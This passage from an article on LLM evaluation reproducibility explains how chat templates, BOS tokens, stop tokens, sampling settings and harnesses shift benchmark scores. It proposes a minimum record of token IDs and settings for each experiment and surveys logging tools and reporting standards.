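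Sampling settings and the choice of computer cluster also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens, shifted it by up to 8. Running the same setup on five clusters changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 6 points for one with 7 billion.

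The researchers compared three prompt formats: a math instruction in the native chat template, the native template alone, and the bare question. Post-trained models did best with the instruction and the template, and their accuracy fell consistently without a template. The researchers note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can be an exception, as Liu and colleagues had found. Testing every model with a chat template, or every model without one, would therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

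The study also tested two models with two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, using the same hardware, sampling settings and seeds. One model scored 26.6 percent with both programs. The other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2 percent with lighteval and 17.7 percent with evalchemy. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the 1 to 2 points the study describes as typical. But each program ran 30 questions with three seeds, so the difference is four answers out of 90, and chance could explain it.

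Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Averaging over seeds reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a wrong template, which affects every run in the same way. Similarly, the average of ten runs without a BOS token can be precise and still differ from the model's score with the token.

They then tested published models again under standardized conditions. Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no meaningful improvement over it. Training from base models produced clearer gains. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5 percent on the five benchmarks used by Liu and colleagues, who had measured 38.2 percent without a template. Oat-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 50.4 percent. A bad template probably doesn't explain this 13-point gain, since the baseline was already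 strong. But on the newer AIME 2025, the two models scored almost the same, at 8.7 and 8.8 percent.

### A minimum record for each experiment

A paper should contain enough detail for another group to rebuild the input and find the cause of a different result, but it doesn't need to describe every line of software. Each item in this record would reveal a failure that has changed results or could easily do so.

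| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Token IDs of one full rendered prompt per condition | missing, added or differently split tokens |
| Template text and its hash | a revised template under the same model name |
| Tokenizer revision | changed tokenizer settings or special tokens |
| BOS setting in the template and the tokenizer | a prompt with no BOS token, or with two |
| Default system text and date | Qwen2.5's default sentence, or a date that changes daily |
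| Generation prompt | a model that continues the user's turn, as Kimi K2 did on vLLM |
| Reasoning setting and treatment of earlier reasoning | a run at medium that the paper compares with a score at high |
| Stop tokens and output limit | replies that run into another turn or end too early |
| Padding side and mask | pad tokens between the prompt and the reply, or pads that receive attention |
| Serving engine, version and provider | ignored settings, added tokens and parser errors |

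The token IDs are the most direct evidence, because they record the combined result of the template, tokenizer and settings. The other items help explain where a difference came from. For example, a template's hash can stay the same while the date it inserts changes, and two runs can have identical prompts but different stop tokens.

A missing stop token can lower a score even if the prompt is correct. If the software doesn't stop when Llama 3.1 generates its end-of-turn token, the model may go on to write and answer a new user question. A program that scores the last number in the text would then score the wrong answer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that it used no stop sequences and relied on the end-of-sequence token. Including the token's ID would also show whether it ends a turn or a whole document, since some models use separate tokens for the two.

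The phrase "no system prompt" can be just as ambiguous, because some chat templates, like Qwen2.5's, insert a default system prompt when none is given. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports no system prompt, but also states that it used the model's chat template, turned thinking off and ran the model in Hugging Face's transformers library. A reader who also knew the template's revision could work out whether the model received any default text.

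Printing one prompt per condition won't reveal problems that affect only some questions, such as a question whose text contains a special token's string. Researchers should therefore save the token IDs for every question, even if the paper prints only one example. At 200 tokens per prompt and four bytes per token, the IDs for all 14,042 MMLU questions would take up only about 11 megabytes.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) is a good example of this kind of reporting. Its supplement prints the input for one test item in every model and template setting, with a visible symbol for each line break. The researchers checked the printed text against the template's tokenized output. They also identify the tokenizer and template revisions and mark where the gpt-oss template inserts the date.

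Before a full run, the researcher can check the same record for errors. Comparing the loss with zero, one and two BOS tokens shows whether a model depends on that token. Reading a few complete prompts and replies can reveal a missing generation prompt or a parser that discards answers. The International Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This comparison would have exposed many of the low starting scores in the audit of reinforcement learning papers.

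### What evaluation software already saves

Log files already contain much of this information. An lm-evaluation-harness results file can include the template's text and hash, the system instruction and its hash, the tokenizer's BOS, end and padding tokens, the software version and a hash for each task. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points*, the program saves model outputs and test questions by default. It can also print an example of the model's input, but only if the user selects that option.

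These fields cover much of the minimum record, but they don't replace the token IDs. A results file can list the tokenizer's BOS token even if the rendered prompt doesn't contain it. And if the harness sends messages to a server that applies its own template, the harness can't record the resulting prompt.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the logs of two other programs. Inspect stores package versions, generation settings and a trace for each question, while HELM stores the prompts, outputs and times of individual requests. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Output* lists cached queries and responses among the files its software can produce. Researchers who publish these logs give readers far more information than a table of scores would.

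Batzner and colleagues built a shared format for evaluation results, with converters for lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. A shared format matters because the choice of evaluation harness can change a model's score. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 percent because the evaluations used different harnesses.

Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the individual answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official replies from Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the local replies contained text and scored slightly above zero. Someone with only the average scores could have mistaken a serving problem for a very weak model. The saved replies revealed the problem, but the researchers note that records in their format aren't always enough to identify the cause if the serving details are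 missing.

Most published results don't include those details. In their database, the inference platform is missing or unknown for 98 percent of evaluation results. When each of the 31 source formats is weighted equally, an average of 27 percent of rows include the platform and 23 percent include the temperature. Some of these gaps may come from how the database collects results, because a setting in a paper's appendix can get lost when someone copies only the table.

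### What reporting standards require

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information accompanies public evaluation results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks, both the model's developer and an outside group had published results. In these pairs, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outside groups reported 16.6 percent of them on average.

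Even these figures are based on a lenient standard. For tests without agents, the reproducibility check requires only the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. A result could pass with no information about its chat template, tokenizer or default system message. The wider project has a field for a prompt template, but a result can leave it empty and still pass this check.

EvalEval, the coalition that runs the project, also asks evaluators to report the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, how context was handled, the test set and the number of attempts. Reporting these details would expose several of the failures in the table above. Adding the template's hash and one list of token IDs would cover much of what is still missing.

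Official guidance is starting to recommend similar practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026, open for public comment until the end of March. It describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to keep full logs, including model inputs, and to record the model version, provider, code version, inference settings and prompt templates. It also lists wrong chat templates among the faults that can weaken a model without an obvious sign in the average score.

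This guidance comes close to the minimum record, but it doesn't specifically include token IDs or a tokenizer revision. An evaluator could follow it by saving the messages and the benchmark's question format, but not what the chat template added. It also covers mainly capability tests and leaves out refusal tests and tests of how models tend to behave, although templates can strongly affect both.

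The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations under its safety chapter to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the same guidance. This requirement gives developers a reason to keep complete records but leaves them to decide what to include.

### When a company hides the rendered prompt

Researchers can't complete this checklist for closed commercial models, but they can still save the exact request, the model version, the date and time, all settings and the complete response. They should describe the result as the behavior of that service on that date. A claim about the weights alone would need evidence that the company's hidden text didn't cause the result.

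Token counts revealed changed prompts at many OpenRouter endpoints, and they can also reveal a change during an experiment. The researcher can send the same short message before and after the experiment and compare the reported counts. If the count rises from 42 to 67, the service has probably added text, though it may have changed its tokenizer.

Repeating a small set of questions throughout the experiment can reveal changes that don't show up in the token count. If the answers shift on a particular day, the researcher can analyze the periods before and after that day separately. This won't identify the cause, since the company may have changed the weights, the prompt or the serving software. Testing a proposed cause on an open-weight model with a known prompt can show whether it is plausible.

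Companies could solve much of this problem without publishing their prompts by returning a hash of the rendered template with each response, so that researchers would know when the template had changed. The hash would have to leave out the user's message, or it would change with every question.

### The cost of testing more templates

Another objection is that every extra template costs money, though the cost can be small for short answers. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models with and without their chat templates, and each condition took about three and a half hours on one or two data-center GPUs. Long reasoning costs more. In the same study, one search-augmented model, Qwen3.5-9B, took 30 hours.

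A researcher can limit the extra computation by running the main template on the full benchmark and the alternatives on a random subset. Testing ten alternatives on 500 MMLU questions each would add 5,000 replies to the original 14,042, or about 36 percent. If two templates lead to different results on 60 of the 500 questions, as in the paired example, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to detect the large effects that could change a paper's conclusion. Detecting smaller effects would take more questions.

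Testing many templates also makes it easier to pick a flattering result. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and each is tested on its own sample of 200 questions. The best of the ten will score about 65 percent on average, by chance. A researcher who reports only this score will overstate the model's performance by about 5 points, and a competing model tested with one template won't get this advantage.

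The remedy is to choose the template on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for initial exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent of the benchmark for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. That split would leave only six to nine of AIME's 30 questions for the final score, so for a test that small, it makes more sense to tune on problems from earlier years.

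When looking for a good template, researchers should make the same number of attempts for every model and report all of them. If the goal is to measure deployed behavior, the product determines the template. Researchers can name that template as the main condition before the run and report results from the others separately to show how much the result depends on the template.
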